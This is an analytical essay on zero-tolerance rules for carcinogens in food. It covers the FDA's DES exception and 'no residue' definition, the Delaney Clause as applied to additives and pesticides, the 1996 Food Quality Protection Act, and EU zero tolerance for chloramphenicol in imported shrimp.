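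For years the FDA had no general standard. It reviewed each drug separately and usually required that the best available test find no residue. Drugs approved before anyone found them carcinogenic sometimes had much weaker tests. In a 1972 memorandum, an FDA veterinary official, Klemens Johnson, listed 19 potentially carcinogenic animal drugs for which the agency had no adequate test. According to Merrill, the director of Johnson's bureau tried to recall and suppress every copy, which led to a congressional investigation.

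The problem that Sullivan had described soon arose with DES. Newer methods found residues from DES implants at levels that methods from a decade earlier would have missed. In 1976 the FDA began proceedings to withdraw its approval of the implants, and two years later an administrative law judge upheld the withdrawal in an initial decision.

The agency also wanted a limit on how far the search for residue had to go. As Cooper asked, "How hard do you have to look?" Every test has a detection limit, so no drug could qualify if the FDA had to prove that no residue at all remained. But if any test were acceptable, a company could offer a poor one. The FDA decided to first estimate how much residue would pose too little risk to matter, and then require a test that could detect anything above that amount.

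It took fourteen years to settle the details. The FDA published versions in 1973, 1977, 1979 and 1985. A court set aside the 1977 version because manufacturers had not had a proper chance to comment on the science. That version would also have required companies to switch whenever a more sensitive practicable test appeared, but the FDA dropped this requirement in 1979 without explaining why. Cooper thought the data requirements looked wildly impractical for most of the drugs concerned. The final rule came out on December 31, 1987, and its basic calculation is still in force. The current text is in the eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals*, the online edition of the federal regulations. It works like this:

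1. The company feeds the drug to laboratory animals in long-term cancer studies. From the tumour rates, the FDA estimates the concentration in the animals' diet that would give them a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. If the company has tested several substances, such as the drug and its breakdown products, the FDA uses the lowest figure. The regulation calls this concentration S<sub>o</sub>.
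2. The FDA assumes that the same concentration in the whole human diet poses no significant risk to people.
3. Only part of the human diet comes from treated animals, so the meat itself can contain more than S<sub>o</sub>. The FDA sets a limit for each edible tissue, S<sub>m</sub>, according to how much of it people eat.
4. An animal's body turns a drug into many compounds, and inspectors can't look for all of them in every organ. The company therefore measures how quickly the residues disappear, and the FDA picks one compound (the marker residue) and one tissue to monitor. R<sub>m</sub> is the concentration of the marker in that tissue when the carcinogenic residue is exactly at S<sub>m</sub>. If the marker is below R<sub>m</sub>, the other edible tissues should be within their limits too.
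5. The company must supply a test that can reliably confirm the marker at R<sub>m</sub>. The FDA also sets a withdrawal period, the number of days before slaughter when farmers must stop giving the drug.

The regulation gives no figures for step 3 and states only that the FDA "will make corrections for food intake". Merrill reports that the 1979 proposal assumed meat to be one-third of the diet, so the example below uses that fraction with an invented drug. In the example, rats with 10 ppm of the drug in their feed have an extra cancer risk of one in ten, and that risk falls in proportion to dose. The marker makes up half of the carcinogenic residue, starts at 4 ppb in the monitored tissue and halves every day once treatment stops.

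| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S<sub>o</sub>, concentration in the whole diet | One in a million is 100,000 times less than one in ten, so 10 ppm ÷ 100,000 | 0.1 ppb |
| S<sub>m</sub>, limit in meat | 0.1 ppb ÷ ⅓ | 0.3 ppb |
| R<sub>m</sub>, level the test must reach | Half of 0.3 ppb | 0.15 ppb |
| Withdrawal period | 4 ppb halved five times is 0.125 ppb | 5 days |

Merrill expected most real drugs to need tests that could detect residues in the very low parts-per-billion range, which many of the approved methods of the late 1970s could not do. The required sensitivity depends on the drug's potency, so a drug a hundred times less potent than this one would need a test that reaches only 15 ppb.

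The resulting one-in-a-million figure is cautious in some respects. It applies to someone who eats the maximum residue every day for life, and the FDA believed the likely risk was several orders of magnitude lower. But step 2 assumes by convention that a given concentration is no more dangerous to people than to rats, and the company does not have to demonstrate this for its drug.

The legal difficulty came from the FDA's 1987 definition, under which meat contained "no residue" if the carcinogen in the total diet did not exceed S<sub>o</sub>. In the example, a laboratory could measure 0.125 ppb of the marker in a piece of liver, confirm its identity and still have to report that the liver contained "no residue". The FDA explained that, in practice, it had never been able to conclude that no trace of a substance would remain.

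### The Justice Department's three answers

In December 1994 the top lawyers at the EPA and at the FDA's parent department asked the Justice Department whether the FDA's 1987 definition of "no residue" was legal. Two appeals courts had already refused to read a de minimis exception into the Delaney Clause, in *Public Citizen v. Young* and *Les v. Reilly*, and the definition looked a lot like one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on October 13, 1995.

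The Office first considered whether the FDA may reject a test because it is too weak to find a significant risk, even if that leaves a drug with no approved test and therefore no approval. It concluded that the FDA may, because the law puts the burden of proving safety on the company, and an agency that had to accept an inadequate test would be presuming safety. *Public Citizen* did not prevent this, because the court there had stopped the FDA from using risk estimates to escape the ban, whereas the ban applies when the FDA rejects a weak test.

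The agencies had also asked whether the FDA must adopt a more sensitive test whenever one becomes available. The Office said it did not have to. The statute doesn't mention such a duty, and Flemming's letter shows that the administration never planned to change its tests with every improvement in chemistry.

The agencies' last question was whether the FDA may treat a residue as "no residue" when an approved test has detected it at a level below significant risk. The Office said that it may not, because Congress had required that no residue "will be found", and a residue detected by an approved test has been found, however insignificant it is. Flemming had called the drugs covered by the exception "perfectly safe" because they left no residue, and he told Congress the same year that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen.

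The best argument for the FDA was that nobody can show that every molecule is gone. If "no residue" can't have its literal meaning, the phrase is ambiguous, and the FDA may interpret it sensibly. The Office replied that Congress had asked for a negative result from an approved test, not proof of absence, and that companies can obtain such a result even though a finer test might find something.

Under this reply, the FDA could still get much of what it wanted. The Office conceded in a footnote that if the agency approved a test that detected residues only at or above the level of significant risk, the practical effect might be indistinguishable from that of the 1987 definition. It still insisted on the difference because Congress had given the FDA discretion over which tests to approve, but not over what to do with a positive result.

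### What the FDA changed

The FDA proposed a correction in January 2002, more than six years after the opinion, and received no comments. The final rule, *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), deleted the old definition, effective January 22, 2003. The FDA kept the risk calculation but now uses it only to judge whether a test is sensitive enough. The test's detection limit, which the rule defines as the lowest concentration the test can confirm, must be at or below R<sub>m</sub>. Farmers must then wait until the marker falls below the detection limit, rather than just to R<sub>m</sub>.

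Suppose the test for the invented drug can detect as little as 0.04 ppb. The marker is at 0.125 ppb after five days, which met the 1987 definition. It drops below 0.04 ppb on the seventh day, so the new rule adds two days to the withdrawal period.

If the company had submitted a less sensitive test with a detection limit of 0.15 ppb, which the FDA could also approve, the period would still be five days. A company therefore has a reason to offer a test that only just qualifies for approval, and the FDA has no duty to look for a better one. The agency acknowledged that withdrawal periods might lengthen for some drugs. It had no data on the cost, which it thought would be very small, and it expected the paperwork to be nearly identical.

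The agency loosened the calculation slightly in 2012. The regulation now defines S<sub>o</sub> and S<sub>m</sub> as concentrations that cause no significant increase in human cancer risk. The default is a risk of one in a million, and a company needs a waiver to use another approach. As of August 2026, the regulation followed the 1995 opinion and defined "no residue" as a marker level below the detection limit of the approved test.

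### Carcinogens inside approved additives

The DES exception covers only substances given to animals, so the FDA dealt with traces in ingredients and packaging by changing what it counted as the additive.

The change began in 1977, when the FDA moved to ban soft-drink bottles made from acrylonitrile, which ongoing tests suggested caused cancer in rats. Early bottles leaked detectable amounts into the drink. A test that could detect 10 ppb found no leakage from a redesigned bottle, but the FDA calculated from the older bottles that some acrylonitrile must still be getting through. It therefore treated acrylonitrile as a food additive that it could not approve. If acrylonitrile had been an animal drug, an undetected residue would have counted as absent. Merrill points out that diet drinks contained about 400 ppm of saccharin, at least 40,000 times the concentration of any acrylonitrile from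 the redesigned bottle.

In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), an appeals court said that the FDA had more freedom than it thought and did not have to apply the definition of "food additive" literally when the amount of a substance was so small that it clearly presented no health concern. The FDA soon took this reasoning further. No manufacturer can make a perfectly pure substance, and many additives contain traces of a carcinogen. In the 1960s and 1970s the agency had generally banned such additives. It made exceptions for lead and arsenic, which are present at very low levels in foods generally, because otherwise it would have had to ban every additive.

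In 1982 the FDA announced what became known as its constituents policy, which applies the Delaney Clause to an additive as a whole. If the additive itself doesn't cause cancer in a standard animal study, a carcinogenic impurity in it does not trigger the ban. The FDA instead estimates the risk from the impurity and decides whether the additive meets the general safety standard. Cooper lists the agency's three reasons for the change: chemists could now identify many substances at around 1 ppb, more and more chemicals were turning out to cause cancer in animals, and the FDA was confident that it could calculate an upper limit on the risk.

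On the same day, the FDA approved D&C Green No. 6, a dye for drugs and cosmetics that contains a carcinogenic impurity. It later approved other dyes and acrylonitrile. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), a federal appeals court upheld the approval of D&C Green No. 5, which contains the carcinogenic impurity p-toluidine. A court had therefore approved the policy three years before *Public Citizen v. Young*, which concerned dyes that themselves caused cancer.

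The policy's scientific weakness is that an additive can pass either because its impurity is harmless at the dose tested or because the study was too small to show the harm. Cooper observed that a carcinogenic impurity presumably makes the whole additive somewhat carcinogenic, even if an animal study is not sensitive enough to show it. By the rule of three, if none of 50 animals develops tumours, the study can exclude only a risk above about 6%. The FDA's separate risk estimate for the impurity is meant to cover this gap, and consumers have to trust that estimate.

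### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, also dissolves caffeine. Some companies use it to decaffeinate coffee beans, which they then rinse and roast. The FDA allows up to 10 ppm to remain. Tasting Table's *Why You Might Want To Avoid The Sam's Club Member's Mark Decaf* reports this limit and a usual residue of 2 to 3 ppm, though it isn't a strong source and mistakenly calls the solvent methyl chloride. A cup made from 10 grams of coffee at the limit would contain at most a tenth of a milligram of the solvent.

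In December 1985 the FDA proposed to ban the solvent in cosmetics because it causes cancer in laboratory animals, but the agency did not change the coffee limit because it considered that amount safe. The FDA was most confident in de minimis exceptions during this period, after *Scott* and before *Public Citizen*.

In November 2023, the Environmental Defense Fund and its allies filed two petitions under the Delaney Clause. The *Color Additive Petition* (2023) asked the FDA to withdraw approval of three solvents used to make colours or mark food: methylene chloride, ethylene dichloride and trichloroethylene. The *Food Additive Petition* (2023) covers the same solvents, plus benzene, in the production of other foods, including coffee. The EPA then banned many other uses of methylene chloride, but food was outside its authority (Food Safety Magazine, 2024). In March 2026, the colour manufacturers'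 association petitioned the FDA to remove the three solvents from the rules for certain colours because manufacturers had permanently stopped using them.

The FDA (2026) announced its decisions on the colour petitions on November 9. It withdrew approval under the Delaney Clause for methylene chloride in ink for marking fruit and vegetables. It also withdrew approval of all three solvents for extracting colour from annatto, paprika and turmeric, but only because the industry had abandoned these uses. Both decisions take effect on January 11, 2027.

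The consumer groups had argued that the Delaney Clause also covered the extraction solvents. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production* (2026), the FDA rejected that argument because any solvent left in the extract would be an impurity in the colour, and the clause does not apply to impurities. Methylene chloride in the ink, however, is a diluent, which is an ingredient of the colour mixture. The outcome for the same chemical therefore depended on whether the manufacturer had added it to the colour mixture or used it to extract the colour, and the FDA did not have to compare how much each use left in food.

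The extraction decision changed little in practice. The trade publication Food Ingredients First (2026) expected no immediate reformulation because manufacturers had already switched. But if the FDA had accepted the groups' argument, other additives with carcinogenic traces would have been open to the same challenge.

A decision on PFAS a few months earlier also depended on the category. A group in Tucson and two individuals had asked the FDA to set limits for 30 of these chemicals in foods such as milk, eggs and lettuce, generally at the detection limit of 0.05 ppb. The FDA refused in a June 2026 letter, sent after a court ordered it to respond. The National Law Review's *FDA Releases Response Letter Denying Request to Set Temporary PFAS Tolerances* (2026) reports that the agency rejected the petitioners' Delaney argument because PFAS in food are contaminants, not additives. The agency also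 said the science was changing too quickly to set lasting limits.

The coffee petition is still undecided. Senator Booker (2026) urged the FDA in March to grant it. The agency reopened the petition for comment until June 29, 2026 and, according to PRIA's *Benzene and Friends May Finally Exit U.S. Food Additives* (2026), asked what practical problems food makers would face in phasing out the solvents. Brown (2026), in *FDA Revokes Some Methylene Chloride Use, But Decaf Decision Still Pending*, confirmed on November 18 that decaffeination with methylene chloride remained legal, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

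### Evasion or a workable law

Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reports that consumer groups think "technicalities" could still allow carcinogens in food. The complaint fits the FDA's record reasonably well. For fifteen years, its regulations let it describe a carcinogen as "no residue" even when a laboratory had measured it. Since 1982, a dye has also been able to contain a known carcinogen without being subject to a clause on carcinogens.

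The FDA's 1987 definition was an evasion, because it gave words a meaning they don't have so that a ban would not apply. But the agency wrote it as a general rule for future drugs, not to rescue a particular one. When better tests found DES in meat, the FDA moved to withdraw the implants instead of redefining the residue. The attempt to suppress Johnson's memorandum is more troubling than the published definition, because the public can't challenge a list it has never seen.

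The FDA was only partly right when it argued that it needed the definition to make the exception usable. It needed some way to ignore undetectable traces, because otherwise no drug could ever have qualified, but that didn't require ignoring traces that its own approved tests had detected. The Justice Department showed that the statute already offered a lawful way to reach almost the same result, and by the FDA's own 2002 estimate, the change cost companies almost nothing. The old definition probably did little harm to anyone's health, but there was little justification for it.

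The constituents policy is harder to judge. Its timing looks bad, since the FDA changed its interpretation partly because chemists were finding more carcinogens, and used the new interpretation to approve a dye the same day. But the clause refers to whether the additive itself causes cancer, a court accepted the FDA's reading, and a ban on every additive with a trace of lead would have left the country with no approved additives. Officials would have had to make exceptions to such a ban anyway, as they already had for lead and arsenic, and with less explanation.

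That defence works best for impurities that manufacturers can't avoid, such as lead. Methylene chloride gets into a paprika extract because a manufacturer chose it as the solvent, and the industry has shown that it can manage without it. The FDA could have accepted the consumer groups' argument about these three colours without disrupting any current production. It probably declined because of what the argument would have meant for other additives. That is a reason to keep the policy, but it isn't evidence that the policy is right about solvents.

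Coffee will be a harder case for the agency. The law's definition of a food additive includes substances used in processing that can reasonably be expected to end up in the food. Decaffeinated coffee is a food, not an additive, so the solvent left in it is hard to describe as an impurity in an additive. The FDA has also now formally found that methylene chloride causes cancer in animals. It could try to rely on *Monsanto*, but the redesigned bottle in that case leaked less than 10 ppb into the drink, if it leaked at all. If all the solvent in 10 grams of coffee at 2 to 3 ppm passed into a 200-millilitre cup, the drink would contain 100 to 150 ppb.

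## The pesticide rule that Congress replaced in 1996

The FDA applied the Delaney Clause to dyes and solvents, while the EPA had to apply it to pesticides, a job it took over in 1970. The EPA asked the National Research Council to study how the clause was working, which led to *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). The EPA then tried to read a de minimis exception into the clause but lost in court, and Congress passed a new law in 1996.

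### Grapes and raisins

Under a 1954 law, the government set a legal limit for each pesticide on each raw crop, weighing the danger to health against the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". It could therefore allow residues of a carcinogen. (Lawyers call such a limit a "tolerance", but it permits some residue, unlike "zero tolerance".) The 1958 food-additive law, with its Delaney Clause, covered residues in processed food but made a large exception. A residue could "flow through" into processed food without separate approval if it was no higher than the limit for the raw crop.

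Drying fruit can raise a residue above the limit set for the fresh fruit. Suppose the limit for a carcinogenic fungicide on grapes is 10 ppm, and a grower's grapes have 4 ppm. Four kilograms of grapes dry into about one kilogram of raisins, so if none of the fungicide washes off or breaks down, the raisins have about 16 ppm. The grapes are legal, but the raisins need their own limit, which the Delaney Clause forbids the EPA to set. Yet someone who eats the raisins takes in no more fungicide than someone who eats the grapes they came from.

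The EPA usually refused to allow the pesticide on the fresh crop too, because farmers often don't know when they spray whether the crop will be sold fresh or processed. It made an exception for the insecticide permethrin on tomatoes in Florida, where growers sold 98% of the crop fresh. According to the National Academies, the research council's parent body, Florida growers could spray but could not send surplus tomatoes for processing, and growers elsewhere could not use permethrin on tomatoes at all. The EPA also refused the insecticide amitraz on apples but allowed it on pears, which had no processed form under its guidelines.

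The National Research Council's committee found no scientific reason for the split. A legal history in its report suggests that Congress hardly noticed it. Legislators considered pesticides necessary and many additives optional, and they added the Delaney Clause to the 1958 bill about two weeks before the House debated it.

### Four rules compared

The EPA asked for the study in 1985 because it was collecting better data on old pesticides and expected to find that many caused tumours and became concentrated in processed food. The National Academies committee reported that officials also feared the clause would keep safer new products off the market.

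The committee built a database of 289 pesticides used on food. The EPA suspected 53 of them of causing tumours, benign or malignant, and had usable potency figures for 28 of the herbicides, insecticides and fungicides among them. For each of the 28, the committee calculated

risk = dose in the diet × potency

with the potency taken from animal studies. It assumed that all food contained the maximum legal residue, and it used the upper end of the plausible range for potency, so the results probably overstate the true risk. The committee told readers to look at the pattern and not at individual numbers.

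It then worked out how much of the total estimated risk each of four rules would remove. Under the negligible-risk rules, the EPA would withdraw a pesticide from a crop if the estimated risk exceeded one in a million.

| Rule | Risk removed | Risk remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero risk, all food | 100% | 0% |
| Zero risk, processed food and the crops it comes from | 55% | 45% |
| Negligible risk, all food | 98% | 2% |
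| Negligible risk, judged on processed food only | about 35% | about 65% |

The second rule was close to a strict application of existing law. It left 45% of the risk because that share came from meat, milk and other foods that the EPA treated as having no processed form. The third rule removed nearly all the risk but withdrew only 32% of the legal limits for the 28 pesticides. On soybeans, for example, a zero-risk rule would have ended the use of 11 herbicides, while the negligible-risk rule would have ended the use of two and still removed 99% of the estimated risk from soybean herbicides.

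Comparing the 98% with the 55%, as critics of the Delaney Clause liked to do, changes both the strictness of the rule and the foods it covers. When both rules cover the same food, zero removes more risk. It removes 100% against 98% for all food, and 55% against 35% when the decision depends only on processed food. So the clause did worse mostly because it covered less food. The better argument against zero is that removing the last 2% of the risk would have required withdrawing the other two-thirds of the limits. The committee refused to endorse a negligible-risk standard unless it covered all pesticides and all food. It also warned that the EPA would achieve less than 98% in practice, because the calculation left out the benefits that might persuade the agency to keep a risky pesticide.

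The National Research Council committee had ties to industry. Its members included Merrill, the former FDA lawyer, and employees of DuPont and FMC. Pesticide makers such as Dow and Rohm and Haas helped pay for publication. These ties are a reason to read the committee's policy advice with some care, but the risk figures came from the EPA.

### How a ban on new carcinogens protected old ones

The EPA was strict in applying the clause to new pesticides. From 1978 it refused every application for a processed-food limit if the pesticide itself caused tumours. But by 1987 it had never used the clause to withdraw an existing limit, usually because it lacked acceptable data. Of 115 older pesticides whose files it had reviewed, only 23% had complete tumour studies, and 36% had no adequate ones. Old, poorly tested pesticides were therefore less likely to be restricted under the clause than new, well-tested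 ones.

In 1983 Rhône-Poulenc applied to use a new fungicide, fosetyl Al, on hops. The EPA refused because the fungicide caused tumours weakly in animals and became concentrated when the hops dried, even though the estimated cancer risk was at most one in 100 million. Hop growers went on using the EBDCs, an older family of fungicides with an estimated risk of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, at least a thousand times higher. Limits that the government had granted before 1978 accounted for about 90% of all the estimated risk.

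The National Academies committee called results like this paradoxical, and the subtitle of its report, *The Delaney Paradox*, gave the problem its name. But the clause was not their only cause. The EPA could have narrowed the gap by enforcing the clause against old pesticides as well, and the committee found no convincing legal or scientific reason to exempt them.

Enforcing the rule evenly would also have caused problems, because about 90% of fungicides by weight were suspected carcinogens and farmers could often substitute one for another. *Comparing the Impact of the Scenarios*, a chapter of the study, estimates the effect of an EPA withdrawal of benomyl, a widely used DuPont fungicide. If apple growers replaced it with equal shares of captan and mancozeb, the estimated risk from apple fungicides would rise by 26%. Withdrawing the EBDCs could raise the risk from tomatoes by nearly half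 but would cut the risk from potatoes by 62%. The committee pointed out that any rule can increase risk in this way if the regulator considers pesticides one at a time. It suggested lowering the limits for all the fungicides on a crop together.

The clause did sometimes reduce exposure. The EPA at first refused to allow permethrin on maize and soybeans because residues became concentrated in processing. The agency approved the use after the label required a longer wait between spraying and harvest, so that residues on the raw crop fell below what accepted tests could detect. The approval depended on a detection limit, but the longer wait also left less permethrin on the crop.

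### Les v. Reilly

In October 1988 the EPA listed pesticides that it had found to cause cancer. The same day, it claimed a one-in-a-million exception for residues in processed food, which a court had refused the FDA a year earlier. The EPA said officials had enforced the clause strictly for thirty years. It was now evading the clause much as the FDA had over dyes, though the 1987 study supported the EPA's position. But an exception for processed food could not tighten the rule for fresh food, and the committee's 98% figure depended on that tightening.

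In May 1989, California, the Natural Resources Defense Council, Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO union federation and several individuals petitioned the EPA to withdraw 14 limits on pesticide residues in processed food. The agency refused most of the request, and the dispute over four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Judge Mary Schroeder applied the reasoning of *Public Citizen v. Young* and set aside the EPA's refusal. The EPA had argued that Congress never meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly under a law on additives. Schroeder answered that the FDA's approval of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, had been the main reason for the clause. The EPA also relied on the 1987 study. The court accepted that others, including Merrill, thought the clause unwise, but said that any change was "for Congress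 to direct".

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 1993. An EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, that the agency didn't "have much option" but to revoke the permits. The EPA's *Benomyl, Trifluralin, Mancozeb, and Phosmet; Revocation of Certain Food Additive Regulations* (1994) records manufacturers' other attempts to avoid revocation. DuPont asked the agency to classify raisins as a raw crop, which would have exempted benomyl on raisins from the clause. The EPA revoked the benomyl limits anyway, in June 1994, five years after the petition. Mancozeb, by contrast, no longer needed a separate limit on raisins, because new data showed that raisins, after the washing that had become typical, contained less of it than the grapes.

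Estimates of the wider damage varied. A California Farm Bureau spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that processors in the state made little use of the four pesticides and that farmers could probably find alternatives, though they were nervous about what would come next. The law professor Frank Cross wrote in *The Consequences of Consensus* (1997) that the EPA later settled a related lawsuit by agreeing to reconsider processed-food limits for about sixty substances. Witnesses told Congress in 1995 that potato growers would lose the two fungicides they needed against blight, and that Florida would lose $14 million of oranges a year to disease. Congress changed the law before anyone could test most of these forecasts.

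### The Food Quality Protection Act

The House passed the Food Quality Protection Act by 417 votes to none, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and President Clinton signed it in August 1996. The law left the text of the Delaney Clause alone but took all pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applied to them. It set one standard for residues in raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". For carcinogens, a House committee explained in its report that this meant a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million, calculated with cautious assumptions.

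The EPA must also add up people's exposure to a pesticide from all foods, drinking water and use around the home, and consider other chemicals that harm the body in the same way. This makes the standard stricter than the third rule in the 1987 study, which judged each pesticide on each crop separately. A pesticide with a risk of 0.3 in a million on each of five crops would have passed that rule for every crop, but its total risk of 1.5 in a million exceeds the limit under the 1996 law.

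The extra margin for children came from another study, the National Research Council's *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children* (1993), which found that children eat more of some foods for their weight than adults do and may be more sensitive to some pesticides. For harms with a safe threshold, regulators usually divide the highest dose that had no effect in animals by 100. The 1996 law requires the EPA to divide by a further 10 unless reliable data show that a smaller margin would protect children. If the highest dose that had no effect was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the usual daily limit would be 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, and the children's margin would reduce it to 0.01.

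The EPA may make an exception and accept a higher cancer risk if farmers need the pesticide to avoid a significant disruption of the food supply, or if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger to their health (Walker 2001, *Some Dangers of Taking Precautions Without Adopting the Precautionary Principle*).

### Too strict, or stricter and better

Cross thought the EPA was already regulating residues too tightly and that the new law might make this worse. In his view, the food industry had traded the Delaney Clause for a standard that environmental groups found protective enough. He argued that compromise works for disputes about values but is a poor way to settle a scientific question. He expected overregulation to damage public health, which worried him more than the industry's costs.

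The consumer lawyer James Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, also considered the new standard stricter, but he counted that in its favour. He pointed out that the old law had always allowed carcinogenic residues in processed food up to the raw-crop limit, and that the new one applied a one-in-a-million test to both fresh and processed food. He even doubted that the paradox had existed, because the EPA could have raised a raw-crop limit slightly to allow for a negligible residue in the processed food. Manufacturers had asked for this, but the EPA refused, saying that a limit should reflect the residue likely to occur. A lawyer quoted by Turner thought the agency often set limits far above actual residues.

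Turner is right about fresh food, where the old balancing test had allowed pesticides with estimated risks as high as one in 10,000, a hundred times the new benchmark. For residues that concentrate in processing, the new law is looser, as Walker noted, because it replaced a ban with a small permitted risk. Some campaigners objected strongly to this. The Vermont group Food and Water said that "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer", and that 35 pesticides that were about to be banned would now stay in use. Turner shared some of their doubts about whether regulators could measure a one-in-a-million risk.

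The 1987 estimates for apples and tomatoes give Cross's worry some support, since they show that removing one fungicide could raise the total risk. But the new law removed the worst feature of the old one. The EPA could now approve a product like fosetyl Al, whose risk was one-hundredth of the benchmark, and let it replace older and riskier fungicides. Cross's objection is most persuasive for a pesticide slightly above the benchmark whose only substitutes are worse, and the law's exception for greater dangers to health covers at least some of those cases.

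### Results since 1996

The law gave the EPA ten years to check about 9,700 existing limits against the new standard. The agency had checked nearly all of them by August 2006 and, by its own count, recommended revoking about 3,200 and changing about 1,200. This was a much broader review of old pesticides than it had managed under the Delaney Clause. Some of the revoked limits were for pesticides that farmers had already stopped using, so the count overstates the change in what people ate.

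Nobody can say how many cancers the law has prevented. The 1987 committee put the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer at about one in four, so an extra risk of one in a million raises it from 0.25 to 0.250001, a difference too small to detect in cancer statistics.

The new standard did not end long delays either. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to ban the insecticide chlorpyrifos from food, mainly because of evidence that it harms children's developing brains. The agency revoked the insecticide's permitted residue limits in 2021, after the Ninth Circuit ordered it to act. In 2023 another appeals court overturned the revocation because the EPA had not properly considered keeping some uses that might be safe. Under the Delaney Clause, the EPA could not have considered that option for a carcinogen that concentrated in processed food.

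## Chloramphenicol in shrimp imported into Europe

In 1994, the European Union banned the antibiotic chloramphenicol in food animals and set no permitted level for residues. In 2001, European laboratories began finding it in Asian shrimp at a few parts per billion or less. The EU has since changed its rules several times to specify how regulators should respond to such small amounts.

### Why the EU set no limit

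Doctors still use chloramphenicol for typhoid, meningitis and eye infections. Doses above about 4 grams a day suppress the bone marrow, which recovers when treatment stops. Much more rarely, the drug causes aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops making blood cells and more than half of patients die. *Chloramphenicol*, a review by Wongtavatchai, McLean and colleagues for the 2004 meeting of a joint expert committee of two UN agencies, gives a frequency of one case in every 24,000 to 40,000 courses of treatment.

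The committee found no relationship between the dose and the chance of aplastic anaemia, a fatal disease. The risk seems to depend on the patient's genes or immune system. Researchers have failed to reproduce the disease in mice and guinea pigs, so animal studies can't establish a safe dose either. There is also some evidence that the drug damages DNA. Regulators normally calculate a residue limit from an acceptable daily intake. Nobody could set an acceptable intake for chloramphenicol, so the EU adopted zero tolerance and put it on a list of drugs that farmers may not give to food animals.

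The law set no limit, so each laboratory's detection limit became the limit in practice. In 1994 a published method for shrimp could detect 1 microgram per kilogram (1 ppb), and by 2002 another could detect 0.08 micrograms per kilogram. Shrimp with 0.5 micrograms per kilogram would have passed the first test and failed the second. According to European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) guidance, *Methodological principles and scientific methods to be taken into account* (Knutsen, Alexander and colleagues, 2018), detection limits in the 1980s and 1990s differed between member states and even within one state, so similar producers got unequal treatment.

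### The events of 2001 and 2002

In September 2001, tests found chloramphenicol in shrimp from China, Vietnam and Indonesia, writes Michael Balogh, a scientist at the instrument maker Waters. European countries responded by closing their borders to fish products, mainly shrimp, and some had food containing the drug destroyed, as Hanekamp and Kwakman (2004), in *Beyond zero tolerance*, recount. Inspectors had also reported poor hygiene and almost no food safety controls. Early in 2002 the EU banned imports from China, where chloramphenicol had turned up in honey, rabbit and poultry as well. (Balogh dates the ban to January in one place and March in another.)

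Nitrofurans, another family of banned antibiotics, then worsened the problem. The Dutch laboratory RIKILT reported its first nitrofuran finding on February 7, 2002. Between February and April, 60% of the imported shrimp samples it tested contained banned substances, mostly nitrofurans. That spring the EU began inspecting all shrimp and poultry from Thailand, Vietnam and Myanmar. On June 14 the FDA announced that it would follow the EU and increase its own checks. Chloramphenicol started the crisis but can't account for all of the lost trade.

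Thailand was the world's largest shrimp exporter in 2001, and its exports fell until 2002. Paul Young, a chemist at Northern Ireland's government veterinary laboratory, told Balogh that in 2002 the country had none of the instruments that European laboratories used to confirm residues. About nine months later, Thai technicians were working in three shifts, day and night, to test everything meant for export, though at first they did not test food for Thai consumers.

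Poorer exporters had to buy and maintain expensive equipment to match their customers' testing. The FAO noted that some couldn't find out how a customer's test worked, because governments had privatised laboratories that then treated their methods as proprietary. Indonesia asked the international committee on veterinary drug residues to consider a limit for chloramphenicol in shrimp. Several delegations replied that illegal use was the main concern.

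### How much was in the shrimp

Most contaminated shrimp contained very little chloramphenicol. Ireland's food safety agency published alerts from across the EU, and 47 of them gave a concentration, mostly for shrimp. For these, Wongtavatchai and colleagues calculated a median of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram and a range of 0.1 to 34. The average in 50 Dutch samples of contaminated shrimp was 0.25. A few results were much higher, including one of 297 in shrimp reported to the European Commission. Some European farmers were also breaking the ban. German inspectors found the drug in 11 samples from cattle, pigs and poultry, out of more than 17,500 taken between 2000 and 2002.

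To estimate how much chloramphenicol people might consume, the committee used the diet of a heavy seafood eater from a survey of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in Washington State. A 60-kilogram person with this diet would eat about 236 grams of seafood a day. The committee assumed that all of it contained the median amount of the drug. The second and third rows below use the same diet with the higher amounts found.

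| Source of chloramphenicol | Amount per day |
| --- | --- |
| Seafood at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram | 0.12 micrograms |
| Seafood at 34 micrograms per kilogram | 8 micrograms |
| Seafood at 297 micrograms per kilogram | 70 micrograms |
| Eye drops, absorbed through the cornea | 2.4 to 6.4 micrograms |
| Medical dose that suppresses bone marrow | more than 4,000,000 micrograms |

The 4-gram medical dose is about 33 million times the typical seafood intake. Hanekamp and Kwakman put the ratio at 150 million or more. Jaap Hanekamp ran a Dutch foundation and wrote several critiques of the EU's policy. Kwakman was president of a seafood importers' association, which paid for their research.

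They also cite a 2001 estimate by the Dutch public health institute for people who ate shrimp containing roughly 0.1 to 10 micrograms of chloramphenicol per kilogram. Under a reasonable worst case, their cancer risk was at most one in 5 billion. Hanekamp thought even this was probably too high, because such estimates usually assume that risk falls in a straight line from large doses to small ones. Much more speculatively, Hanekamp and Wijnands suggest that low doses of some carcinogens may even be protective.

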